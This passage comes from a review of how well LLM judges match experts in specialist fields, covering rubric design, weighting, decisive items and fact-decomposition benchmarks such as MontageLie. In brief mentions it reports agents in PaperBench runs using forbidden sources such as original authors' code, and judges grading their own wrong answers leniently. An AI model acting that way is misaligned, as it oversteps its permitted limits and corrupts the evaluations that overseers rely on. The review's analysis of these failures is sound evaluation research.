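The dietitians agreed with each other on the overall choice 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 falls short of the experts, and that a persona helps somewhat but not on every question.

The evidence for the persona is very limited. Every figure for the overall choice is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the team compared the judge with one combined expert verdict for each of the 25 items. If so, the persona changed the result on one item in each field. The narrower questions had only about ten items per criterion, so the fall in clarity from 70% to 40% amounts to three items.

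The gap between the judge and the experts may be larger than it looks, because a combined verdict is easier to agree with than an individual's. If one answer in each pair was better and the experts erred independently, agreement of 72% to 75% between individuals implies that each expert would match the combined verdict about 83% to 85% of the time. The judge matched it 60% to 68% of the time. With 25 items, however, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from about 48% to 83%.

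In their comments, the experts raised problems that GPT-4 often missed. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim that carbohydrates raise a health risk, and another to an answer that failed to warn a person with diabetes about the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the answers. Like the experts, though, it tended to favour answers that referred people to a professional.

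Some of the disagreement was more about how well an answer suited its reader than about facts. GPT-4 treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts often preferred a short answer that a worried client could take in. One psychologist pointed out that a long list of symptoms might alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Knowing how a reader might react is also professional knowledge, and a reference answer wouldn't necessarily convey it. GPT-4 wrote its explanations after choosing an answer, so they may not reveal why it chose that one.

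Szymanski and colleagues suspected that models learn the preferences of ordinary users, whose ratings developers use in training, so they recruited ten lay people for each field. GPT-4 agreed with the lay people on 80% of the items in both fields, and on 76% when it had the expert persona. These results fit the suspicion, but if the rates also rest on 25 combined verdicts per field, GPT-4's agreement with lay people differs from its agreement with experts by four or five items in each. The study reports a p-value below 0.0001, which such small counts could not produce.

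### The Polish appeal-board examination

A judge model was still unreliable with a reference in a Polish study of a longer and more technical text. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership have to write a judgment in a test case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model, take the 2025 examination. The official committee marked the models' judgments, and so did GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o's prompt contained the marking scheme and a list of the correct findings, most of them with the relevant article of law.

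| Criterion (maximum) | Marker | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | Committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | Committee | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| | GPT-4o | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Style and language (10) | Committee | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| | GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total (100) | Committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| | GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |

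The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three judgments and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. Subtracting a constant from GPT-4o's marks would not fully correct them, because the committee put 29 points between the best and worst judgments, while GPT-4o put 5 points between them and ranked Claude's first.

The committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist, GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem, and Bielik had mostly repeated provisions from the case description without interpreting them. GPT-4o gave each of the three 28 out of 30 for its use of the law.

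The prompt included the correct articles, so the judge could have detected at least some of the wrong ones by comparison. Ignorance of Polish law is therefore not the whole explanation. The reference also listed the correct conclusions, but the judge still had to decide whether each judgment's argument led from the law and the facts to its ruling. In another part of the same study, GPT-4o extracted formal details such as filing dates and fees from about a hundred cases with roughly 97% accuracy, so it could read this kind of material, but following the legal argument was apparently much harder.

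The experiment covers only three texts, one case and one judge. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments and may have marked them more harshly, though its members denied this. But citing a non-existent article is an error regardless of who wrote the judgment. Even the committee found the texts convincing at first and noticed the faults only on a closer reading.

*BriefMe* (2025), a study of American legal briefs, suggests the opposite. It had an LLM judge score summaries and continuations of legal arguments from 1 to 5, then asked experts how fair each score was.

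The judge's scores received average fairness ratings of 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 on the two tasks, higher than any human assessor's. However, the Polish committee arrived at its scores independently, which is harder than approving a score already on the page, so the fairness ratings are weaker evidence that the judge's scores were right.

### Forty-nine healthcare studies

The most favourable figures for judges in a specialist field come from Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. They screened 11,727 publications and found 49 studies from 2023 to January 2026 that used a judge, a GPT model in 36 of them. Agreement with people depended on the kind of task:

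- 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, such as checking whether a clinical note is complete;
- 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments;
- 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

These numbers mix several statistics, so 0.9 does not mean that a judge and a physician agreed on 90% of items.

For complex reasoning, LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. In HealthBench, a test of health conversations that involved 262 physicians, macro F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 for agreement between the judge and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 for agreement among physicians. Macro F1 gives equal weight to each type of verdict. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests with 49 clinicians, the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, was 0.47 between a panel of LLM judges and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

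The high figures for documentation are consistent with Szymanski and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 fell short of the experts as a judge, because the documentation tasks require less domain knowledge. A judge can check a note for completeness using a list and the text it is given, whereas GPT-4 had to identify sound dietary advice without help.

The results on complex reasoning are harder to reconcile. HealthBench gave its judge specific criteria written by physicians, so part of the expertise was in the prompt, while Szymanski and colleagues asked broad questions such as which answer was better. This difference is a more likely explanation than low agreement among physicians. Low agreement makes the experts' level easy for a judge to match, but the dietitians and psychologists did not agree much better than the physicians. If they chose each answer about equally often, their 72% to 75% agreement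 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.44 to 0.50. Szymanski and colleagues also used an older judge than most of those in the review. Nobody varied these conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

Li and colleagues are cautious about the figures because 13 of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. They also note that a judge trained on much the same data as the model it grades may have the same gaps in knowledge and therefore accept the same errors. In the finance experiment, judges were more lenient towards their own wrong answers, which supports this concern.

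None of the 49 studies tested whether the judge considered the patient's history. A drug recommendation that is correct in general can be dangerous for someone who already takes another medicine, so a judge needs that history to assess it. Similarly, a judge of patent claims needs the inventor's description of the invention.

### Fault diagnosis in 5G networks

In August 2026, Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues used three frontier models to judge free-text answers from three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (*Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis*, 2026). The small models explained faults in mobile networks and answered questions about network standards. The judges marked all three correct on at least 90% of the fault diagnoses but on fewer than 60% of the standards questions. Average agreement between the judges was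 at least 0.90 in every run, which Sengupta and colleagues take to mean that the grades are consistent and reproducible.

That is a reasonable claim about consistency, but it doesn't show that network engineers would give the same grades. If two judges agree on 90% of pass-or-fail items and err independently, each is right about 95% of the time. If they tend to make the same errors, they can still agree on 90% of items while each is wrong on far more than 5%. For example, three judges that had all learned an outdated version of a standard would all pass an answer based on that version.

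High agreement on the fault diagnoses is also weaker evidence of the judges' consistency, because most answers passed and chance agreement is at least 82%. Passes and fails are more evenly split on the questions about standards, where chance agreement would be only a little above 50%, so agreement of 0.90 there is stronger evidence of consistency.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B (both 2024), agreed with each other more than with people. Their scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both also gave scores that were too high on average. Frontier judges are much stronger, so the gap may differ in size in the 5G study. A shared reference can also increase agreement between judges. In the experiments with 11 open models, it raised average pairwise agreement from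 76.6% to 81.4%.

### Whether stronger models have narrowed the gap

Newer judges have probably narrowed the gap with experts, although the evidence is indirect. GPT-5 followed references that GPT-4o ignored. Among judges released in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with PhD students on patent examination letters almost as well as the students agreed with each other. GPT-5.5 agreed with graduates on AI-written research reports at least as often as the graduates agreed with each other, though on only ten pairs. These studies used different documents and experts from the earlier ones, so they can't measure how much of the improvement comes from the model.

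The finance results give a reason to expect judges to improve as models answer more of the questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. In pairwise grading without a reference, its kappas correspond to picking the correct answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer and 65% on the rest, or roughly 81% overall. If a model answered 95% of the questions correctly and had the same two rates, it would pick the correct answer about 88% of the time overall.

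A more capable judge helps most when it grades models weaker than itself. But developers often want to grade the newest models, which may know as much as the judge. Their remaining errors are likely to be on questions the judge would also get wrong, and even a more capable judge still needs a correct reference answer or an expert for those questions.

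## How rubrics are written and scored

A rubric is another way to give a judge knowledge it may lack. It lists what any good document of a given kind should contain, so unlike a reference answer, which shows one good document, it also works when several documents would be acceptable. The transfer argument's second premise, that a judge can apply a technical field's criteria, therefore depends partly on how people write those criteria and turn the judge's verdicts into a score.

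### The choices in a rubric

The simplest rubric describes good work in a few sentences, and the judge gives one overall score. A longer rubric lists separate criteria, and the judge scores each one on a scale or marks it yes or no. The criteria can be general ("the components have the right connections") or specific to one document ("the processor connects to the memory"). The judge needs less knowledge to apply specific criteria, but someone has to write new ones for every document.

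To turn yes/no verdicts into a score, many rubrics use a weighted average. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, gives the formula:

score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the document meets item i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the item's weight. Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), 415 of the 3,934 items are negative. These lower the numerator when the document commits the fault, but the denominator sums only the positive weights. With yes/no verdicts, a document that meets a rubric's only two positive items, worth 10 and 5, but commits a fault worth −5 would score (10 + 5 − 5) / 15, or 67%.

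If rubric items have no weights, several trivial items can count for more than an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France, where an incorrect answer scores higher than the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping items cause a similar problem, since a document earns credit several times for the same quality.

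Weights can also decide the outcome when criteria conflict. In an example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one travel plan offers two options with costs and another gives a single concise recommendation. The first plan wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. If a rubric lists criteria without a rule for such conflicts, the judge decides which criteria matter more in a way that nobody can inspect.

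The judge can grade all the items in one request or each one separately, which costs more. Either the judge or a program can then add up the item scores. The JudgeMoE paper by Liu and colleagues recommends reporting the score range and the rule for extracting the score along with the results, because both are part of the measurement.

### Drilling reports

Crews on oil and gas wells compile a Daily Drilling Report, in which each entry covers one activity. *LiveDrill*, by Sengupta, El Khair and colleagues, describes a system that writes these entries from the well's sensor readings. In one example, the correct entry records lowering a 12¼-inch drilling assembly from 6,213 to 6,401 feet. The system's version reads like a real entry but gets nearly every detail wrong, with a 12½-inch hole, a different tool and depths from 6,250 to 6,350 feet.

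Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, in *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested whether judges of different sizes could grade such sentences. The judge compared the generated sentence with the correct one, and the researchers compared its scores with those of human experts. They used three protocols:

- a minimal prompt that produces one overall score;
- a prompt with eight weighted criteria, in which the judge works out the total itself;
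- a prompt with weighted criteria, after which a separate program works out the total.

The most important criterion, worth 50% of the score, is whether the main operation matches. The next six share 43.75%, and the last, worth 6.25%, covers details such as fluid losses. A sentence that names the right operation but gets everything else wrong would therefore score 5 out of 10, the same as one that gets everything right except the operation.

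Only judges with at least 70 billion parameters handled the technical constraints well. Smaller judges failed on numbers and terminology even with the full rubric, and the rubric's structure tended to amplify their errors. Larger judges agreed with the expert annotators much more when given detailed instructions distilled from those experts than when given the minimal prompt.

Benzine and colleagues attribute the small judges' failure to a lack of reasoning capacity. Failure to recognise jargon could produce the same result, because a judge has to interpret "rih" as "run in hole" to match the operation. The prompt included the correct sentence, so the task did not require knowledge of what had happened in the well, but the rubric and reference were not enough when the judge could not reliably compare 12¼ with 12½.

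Larger judges were more consistent, but the choice of prompt and aggregation still caused large shifts in reliability and calibration. Benzine and colleagues recommend leaving the arithmetic to a program, which might make scores more consistent. For example, their rubric tells the judge to skip the last criterion if it doesn't apply, which leaves 93.75 points available. A perfect sentence then scores 10 if the judge rescales the total, but 9 if it only rounds 9.375 to a whole number. A program applies the same rule every time and records which criterion lost points.

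### Acceptance tests

Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, left the arithmetic to the judge. The documents were acceptance tests for a billing platform. These scripts state, in structured English, what the software should do in a given situation. Product owners wrote 100 feature requests, and GPT-4.1 wrote a script for each. Three senior quality engineers then scored how completely the scripts covered the requests, using four weighted criteria:

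- 40% for the range of scenarios, including errors and unusual cases;
- 30% for fit with the stated requirements;
- 20% for issues specific to the type of web request;
- 10% for the precision of the checks.

The engineers' overall score was the weighted sum. The judge received the same rubric but returned only one coverage percentage, with comments. Twenty configurations of models from 2024 and 2025 each graded all the scripts five times, and the table shows a selection. "Reasoning" is the setting for how much the model works through a problem before answering, and "valid at first attempt" is the share of replies the software could read without a retry.

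| Judge | Average error, points | Exact match | Within 5 points | Valid at first attempt | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.07 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 96.6% | $1.01 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 6.16 | 5.0% | 45.6% | 99.8% | $78.96 |
| GPT-4o | 8.34 | 9.6% | 61.4% | 100% | $16.76 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 8.61 | 0.4% | 66.8% | 99.8% | $0.76 |
| GPT-5 Nano, low reasoning | 9.70 | 4.6% | 51.6% | 94.0% | $0.74 |
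| GPT-5 Nano, high reasoning | 17.01 | 4.8% | 30.0% | 91.0% | $4.66 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high reasoning | 18.78 | 4.6% | 20.4% | 85.4% | $0.63 |

Huang and colleagues recommend GPT-4o Mini as the most accurate judge and one of the cheapest. Its lead over GPT-5 is only 0.09 points, well within GPT-5's variation between runs, but it is much cheaper. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's error from 7.69 points at the low setting to 6.16 at the high setting, but made GPT-5 Nano and both open-weight models worse.

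The average error doesn't show whether a judge can tell a good script from a poor one, so the success of a small judge may not contradict the drilling study. Suppose the experts' scores were spread evenly between 80 and 100. A judge that answered 90 every time, without reading the scripts, would have an average error of 5 points and beat all 20 configurations. Huang and colleagues also subtract the error from 100 to get a performance score, and this judge would score 95%. They report neither the spread of the experts' scores nor a correlation, so readers can't rule this out. The high rate of exact matches for GPT-4o Mini may only mean that the model and the experts tend to use the same round numbers.

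### What yes/no items gain and lose

With yes/no items, a judge doesn't have to work out what an expert means by 85%. The judge and the expert can still disagree about what counts as a pass, but an evaluator can see which items they disagree on and count false passes and false fails separately. Simple items may also be easier for the model. *DTScribe* (2026), a study of reports for digital twins (computer models of physical systems), suggests that judges are more accurate when they check whether a source supports a statement than when they balance several criteria in one quality score. The study offers this only as a possible explanation for its results.

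Pass/fail scoring mainly loses information about degree. A document with 20 hazards fails the item "every listed hazard has a safeguard" whether one safeguard is missing or all 20 are. The rubric's writer could split the item into 20, one for each hazard, but hazards might then outweigh everything else unless the writer also reduced their weights. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that information about confidence is also lost when all items have equal weight, because a verdict the judge was unsure of counts as much as one it was confident about.

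### Rubrics written by professionals

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested yes/no items on legal and financial advice. A group of 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 items, between 10 and 30 for each task. Each item had to be correct, cover exactly one point, contain all the information needed to grade it and have a verdict most readers could agree on. Together, a task's items had to cover everything in a perfect answer without repetition. For each item, the professionals first chose one of six levels of importance and then a weight, from +10 for an essential point to −10 for an error that makes the answer invalid or harmful. When independent experts reviewed the rubrics, agreement on their validity was 93.9%.

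To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three models from 2025 grade GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. Each model's agreement figures are averaged across the two experts.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

This is a fairer test than comparing a judge with a panel's average, because it measures every grader against individual experts. On kappa, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini matched the experts slightly better than the experts matched each other, but they did slightly worse on macro F1. This is good evidence that a judge can apply specialist criteria once professionals have put their expertise into the rubric items. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality* reaches a similar conclusion about user stories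 (short software requirements), provided the evaluation criteria are clear.

PRBench measures agreement only on the items in its rubrics. A judge and an expert using the same rubric can agree on every item while both ignore a fault that the rubric omits. With a kappa of 0.60, they would also still disagree on about one item in five if passes and fails are equally common.

Graders may agree less on minor items than on important ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a second judge graded research reports from three systems. Their kappa was 0.48 on optional items and between 0.53 and 0.57 on more important ones, so giving essential items more weight may also give more weight to the more reliable verdicts. But for the best system, kappa was only 0.31 on the core items and 0.42 on the optional ones. Raw agreement was higher on the core items (77% against 73%), so the low kappa may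 simply reflect how few core items a good report fails.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

Physicians also wrote the criteria in HealthBench, where the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases to find out why they disagreed. The physicians were split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were passes, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. They actually agreed about 78% of the time, which gives a kappa of only about 0.38. Agreement was considerably better among the lawyers and finance professionals in PRBench.

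Differences in physicians' strictness and badly worded criteria explain little of the disagreement between physicians. Strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion being judged accounted for 15.8% of that variation, but for at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Supplying the missing context should therefore reduce disagreement, though missing context and ambiguous phrasing together explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

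These results cover 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. Akyürek and colleagues count 48,562 criteria in the whole benchmark, so the physicians' disagreement may be weak evidence about criteria written for a single case.

### PaperBench's tree of requirements

A longer document may need hundreds of items. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and arranged the requirements for each paper in a tree. The root is the goal of reproducing the paper's main contributions. It is divided into individual contributions, then into increasingly detailed requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Together, the 20 trees have 8,316 of these final items, or leaves.

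The judge marks each leaf as pass or fail, and a program gives each branch the weighted average of the items below it. A leaf's weight in the final score is therefore the product of its shares at each level. If a paper has four equal contributions, a leaf in a branch with five equal leaves counts for 5% of the total (¼ × ⅕), and one in a branch with 50 counts for 0.5%. This stops a contribution from dominating the score just because it has more leaves.

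For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the whole rubric, the leaf's requirement and the relevant files. Starace and colleagues tested the judge separately on partial reproductions of five papers that people had graded. The table gives the results for judges released in 2024 and January 2025.

| Judge | Macro F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
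| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1, high reasoning | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge and call it a reasonable stand-in for a human, though less accurate than an expert. The choice of judge mattered a lot, even though the items were small and precise. GPT-4o-mini did only slightly better than random verdicts, yet it was the most accurate judge in the acceptance-test study, which is another reason to doubt what that study's average error measured.

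Writing the rubric trees was harder to automate than grading. Each tree took several weeks to write with one of the paper's original authors, and the team had difficulty training others to write them well.

### Nine items out of ten

A rubric that gives every item equal weight can score a document missing its main evidence as highly as one with a minor omission. For example, a safety argument sets out why a system is safe enough to use. Its top claim rests on smaller claims, and those rest on evidence such as test results. Suppose the top claim is that a train's automatic brake will stop the train before a red signal, brake tests were to be the only evidence for it, and the rubric has ten yes/no items. A document that describes the system, lists the hazards and meets every other item except the one for brake tests scores 90%, the same as a document that has the tests but doesn't define its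 terms.

Giving the evidence item more weight only partly solves the problem. If it has a weight of 3 and the other nine items have a weight of 1 each, the document without brake tests falls to 75%, but so does a document that has the tests and lacks three minor items. The first document would score below 50% only if the evidence item outweighed the other nine combined.

PRBench's weights also allow an answer to score highly without an essential item. The top level is for items "without which the response would fail to adequately address the prompt". An answer that lacks one such item, worth 10, but meets sixteen other items worth 5 each still scores 80 out of 90, or 89%.

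The alternative is to make some failures decisive:

score = g × Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here g is 1 if the document meets every decisive item and 0 if it fails any of them. If the evidence item is decisive, the document without brake tests scores 0, and the document with undefined terms still scores 90%.

PaperBench scores submissions item by item, but some failures automatically score 0. A submission without a script that runs its code gets 0 on every item about execution or results, even if the code looks good. In the PaperBench evaluation, Starace and colleagues also gave a total score of 0 to ten of 646 runs because the agents had used forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code. GAIK's *Report Writing Evaluation*, a guide to grading generated reports, deducts 2 points for a serious fault by default but suggests automatic rejection for legal or compliance work. A practitioner interviewed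 by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) for *Who Validates the Validators?* likewise distinguished criteria that an output may sometimes fail from those it "must absolutely pass".

One wrong verdict on a decisive item determines the result, whereas in a weighted average, wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the items that a document meets, and its errors are independent. It will fail 40% of perfect documents (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if all ten items are decisive, but only 5% if one is. Wrong passes are more dangerous. A judge that accepted absent elements as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Zhu's test would pass about one in ten documents without brake tests. It therefore makes sense to have few decisive items and to ask an expert to check those, which takes far less time than checking the whole document.

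A score of 0 also doesn't show a developer whether a draft is improving. Starace and colleagues included partial credit for this reason, since an agent can write most of the correct code without reproducing any result. Publishing the weighted average next to the pass-or-fail result would show both how much a draft has improved and whether it meets the full standard.

Some evidence suggests that the scoring formula hardly matters. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and verdicts fixed and changed only how a program combined them. Neither a tree nor a more elaborate weighting scheme consistently improved accuracy. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, a plain weighted list did best, and with Llama 3.1 405B the extra weighting added only 0.27 percentage points. The study concludes that the design of the criteria matters more, which fits PatentScore, where the weights also made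 almost no difference. But the experiment only compared ways of averaging and did not include decisive items. If decisive failures were rare, average accuracy would also change little, even if those failures mattered most.

A rubric item can be decisive or not depending on the rest of the document. If track measurements independently supported the claim about the brake, the missing tests would be a weakness but not fatal. A fixed list can allow for this only with an item about the argument's structure, such as "every claim has at least one piece of evidence", and the judge then has to trace the links between claims and evidence itself.

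### Faults nobody foresaw

A rubric written in advance can cover only the faults its writer thought of. None of PatentScore's criteria, for example, would catch the swapped parts in the phone claim. An open item such as "the document has no other serious fault" would in principle catch such faults, but the judge would then have to rely on its own knowledge, which the rubric was supposed to supplement.

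Experts can revise their criteria as they grade, as Shankar and colleagues observed in 2024. Nine industry practitioners tried a tool in which GPT-4 suggested criteria for checking the output of a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs that were mostly proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before looking at outputs.

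Adding an item for a newly discovered fault closes a gap in the rubric, while changing "all" to "most" because the model often fails lowers the standard to what the model can do. Lowering the standard may be acceptable for tweets, but a rule that every hazard needs a safeguard shouldn't become weaker because many drafts break it.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among domain experts and lay users, but did not establish whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to the particular outputs they saw. Some kinds of criteria became less common after participants had seen outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. Reading outputs can therefore lead reviewers to overlook faults as well as find them.

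Revision also takes up experts' time. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks in 2025 while it built a chatbot that advises teachers. Teaching experts helped write the criteria, but their limited knowledge of AI made this hard, and they tired of repetitive tasks. Different people may also write very different rubrics. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), users' final criteria varied widely in detail, in the number of points on the scale and in whether they included examples. Whenever a rubric changes, someone has to regrade the earlier documents, or a difference between two systems' scores may only reflect the new rubric.

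A model can revise a rubric more cheaply, but this is risky if nothing checks its revisions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Claude Opus rewrote checklists over several rounds. Without a check, the rubric's performance collapsed in the same way whether Haiku, Sonnet or Opus applied it. These judges agreed with each other on 97% to 98% of individual items, so switching judges would not have fixed the problem.

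When the researchers added a procedure that could reject bad revisions, every measure stayed within 6 points of its starting value. On datasets with human labels, the procedure accepted or rejected revisions using one set of labelled examples, and the researchers measured the result on another. Splitting the examples this way would also show whether an expert's revisions had improved a rubric or only fitted it to the drafts the expert had read.

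## Why checking facts one by one misses the relations between them

The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that a document can be judged by judging each of its parts separately. This holds when the parts are independent, like the items on a shopping list. The parts of a technical document have to fit together, so the document as a whole can be wrong even if every part is correct when checked on its own.

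### What can be wrong with a relation

A component is a part that a document names, such as a device element, a claim or a piece of evidence. A relation is a stated or implied link between components. Every relation has a type, such as "supports" or "causes", and sometimes a number, as when one controller operates two valves. Most types have a direction. For example, test results can support a safety claim without the claim supporting the results. "Is connected to" is an exception because it means the same in both directions.

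A relation can be wrong in five ways:

| Error | Correct document | Faulty document |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The processor is connected to the memory | Lists the processor and the memory but no connection |
| Reversed | The pump feeds the tank | The tank feeds the pump |
| Wrong type | The sensor controls the valve | The sensor monitors the valve |
| Wrong number | One controller operates both valves | Each valve has its own controller |
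| Inconsistent with others | Pump A starts before B, and B before C | Adds that C starts before A |

In the last row, "C starts before A" could be true on its own, but not together with the other two statements.

The swapped phone claim is missing the relation between the processor and the memory, and it has an incorrect one between the communication subsystem and the memory. The swap doesn't change the link between the processor and the subsystem because that link has no direction.

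A rubric can't list every possible error in the relations between components. Ten components form 90 directed pairs, so with five types of relation there are 450 possible links. If the correct design has 12 of them, someone can write 12 rubric items, and the judge can check that each link is present. Most of the other 438 would be errors, and nobody will write an item for each. One general item, such as "the document states no other links", would cover them all, but the judge would then have to find every link in the document and compare it with the list. Inconsistencies are even harder to list because they involve several relations at once.

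### Decomposition and FActScore

Many automatic fact-checkers never grade a long text as a whole. They use decomposition, which means splitting the text into small statements and checking each one separately. The best-known version comes from *FActScore* (2023), which researchers have mostly applied to short biographies. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, each a short statement with a single piece of information, and a checker compares each fact with a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

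score = supported facts / all facts in the text

Checking facts one by one has two advantages over a single overall verdict. A half-right sentence gets half the credit, and a developer can see which half was wrong.

The method also relies on three assumptions listed in *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source's own statements don't conflict or overlap. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) point out a fourth, that a text made up of true claims is itself true.

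Suppose the correct version of an incident report reads: "The pressure rose. The valve opened. Flow started." A reader will infer that the pressure opened the valve, as it would with a relief valve. Swapping the first two events gives "The valve opened. The pressure rose. Flow started." This suggests that opening the valve caused the pressure to rise, so an engineer would look for a fault in the valve instead of upstream of it. Both versions score 3 out of 3, because they contain the same three true statements and the formula only counts facts.

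However, decomposition can preserve a relation that the text states outright by making it a separate atomic fact. The swapped phone claim breaks down into six facts: the device has a processor, a memory and a communication subsystem, the memory stores an address database, and the subsystem is connected to the processor and to the memory. The inventor's description supports all of them except the connection between the subsystem and the memory, so the claim scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. The checker finds the error but gives it the same weight as a minor detail.

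FActScore measures whether the statements in a text are true, but not whether any are missing, so it cannot detect an omitted relation. A claim that listed the three components and the database without connecting them would score 4 out of 4.

### MontageLie

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this weakness with a benchmark called MontageLie. It has 1,303 instances, each built from a long source text and a correct summary. About half of the sources are transcripts of television series and the rest are literary texts. The sources average 4,200 words and the summaries 259.

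GPT-4o-mini (2024) broke each summary into a sequence of events, which the researchers shuffled. The model then wrote a new summary in the shuffled order, adding one event at a time, with the instruction that each happened after the ones before it. The resulting text is fluent and contains the right events, but in the wrong order.

To control the difficulty, the researchers measured how far each shuffled sequence departs from the original:

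shuffle degree = inversions / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of events, and an inversion is a pair of events in the wrong order. The denominator is the total number of pairs. The incident report has three events, so it has three pairs: pressure and valve, pressure and flow, and valve and flow. Swapping the first two events inverts only the first pair, so the shuffle degree is 1/3, or about 0.33.

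Each summary has four shuffled versions, with shuffle degrees of 0.80 to 0.90 (easy), 0.55 to 0.65 (medium), 0.30 to 0.40 (hard) and 0.05 to 0.15 (extreme). The incident report would count as hard. GPT-4o-mini also rephrased every version with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, while keeping its meaning. A judge therefore can't succeed just by comparing sentence order.

In a check of 50 instances, human raters found that at least 98% of the shuffled versions at each level kept the original events and at least 96% had a different meaning. One of the two raters was an author of the study.

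The table gives each method's AUC, which is the percentage chance that it scores a correct summary above a shuffled one. Random guessing gives 50. The judges in the first three rows compared the whole summary with the source, using a prompt adapted from G-Eval. AlignScore uses a smaller trained model to check one sentence at a time.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
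| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole text | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| ROUGE-1 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

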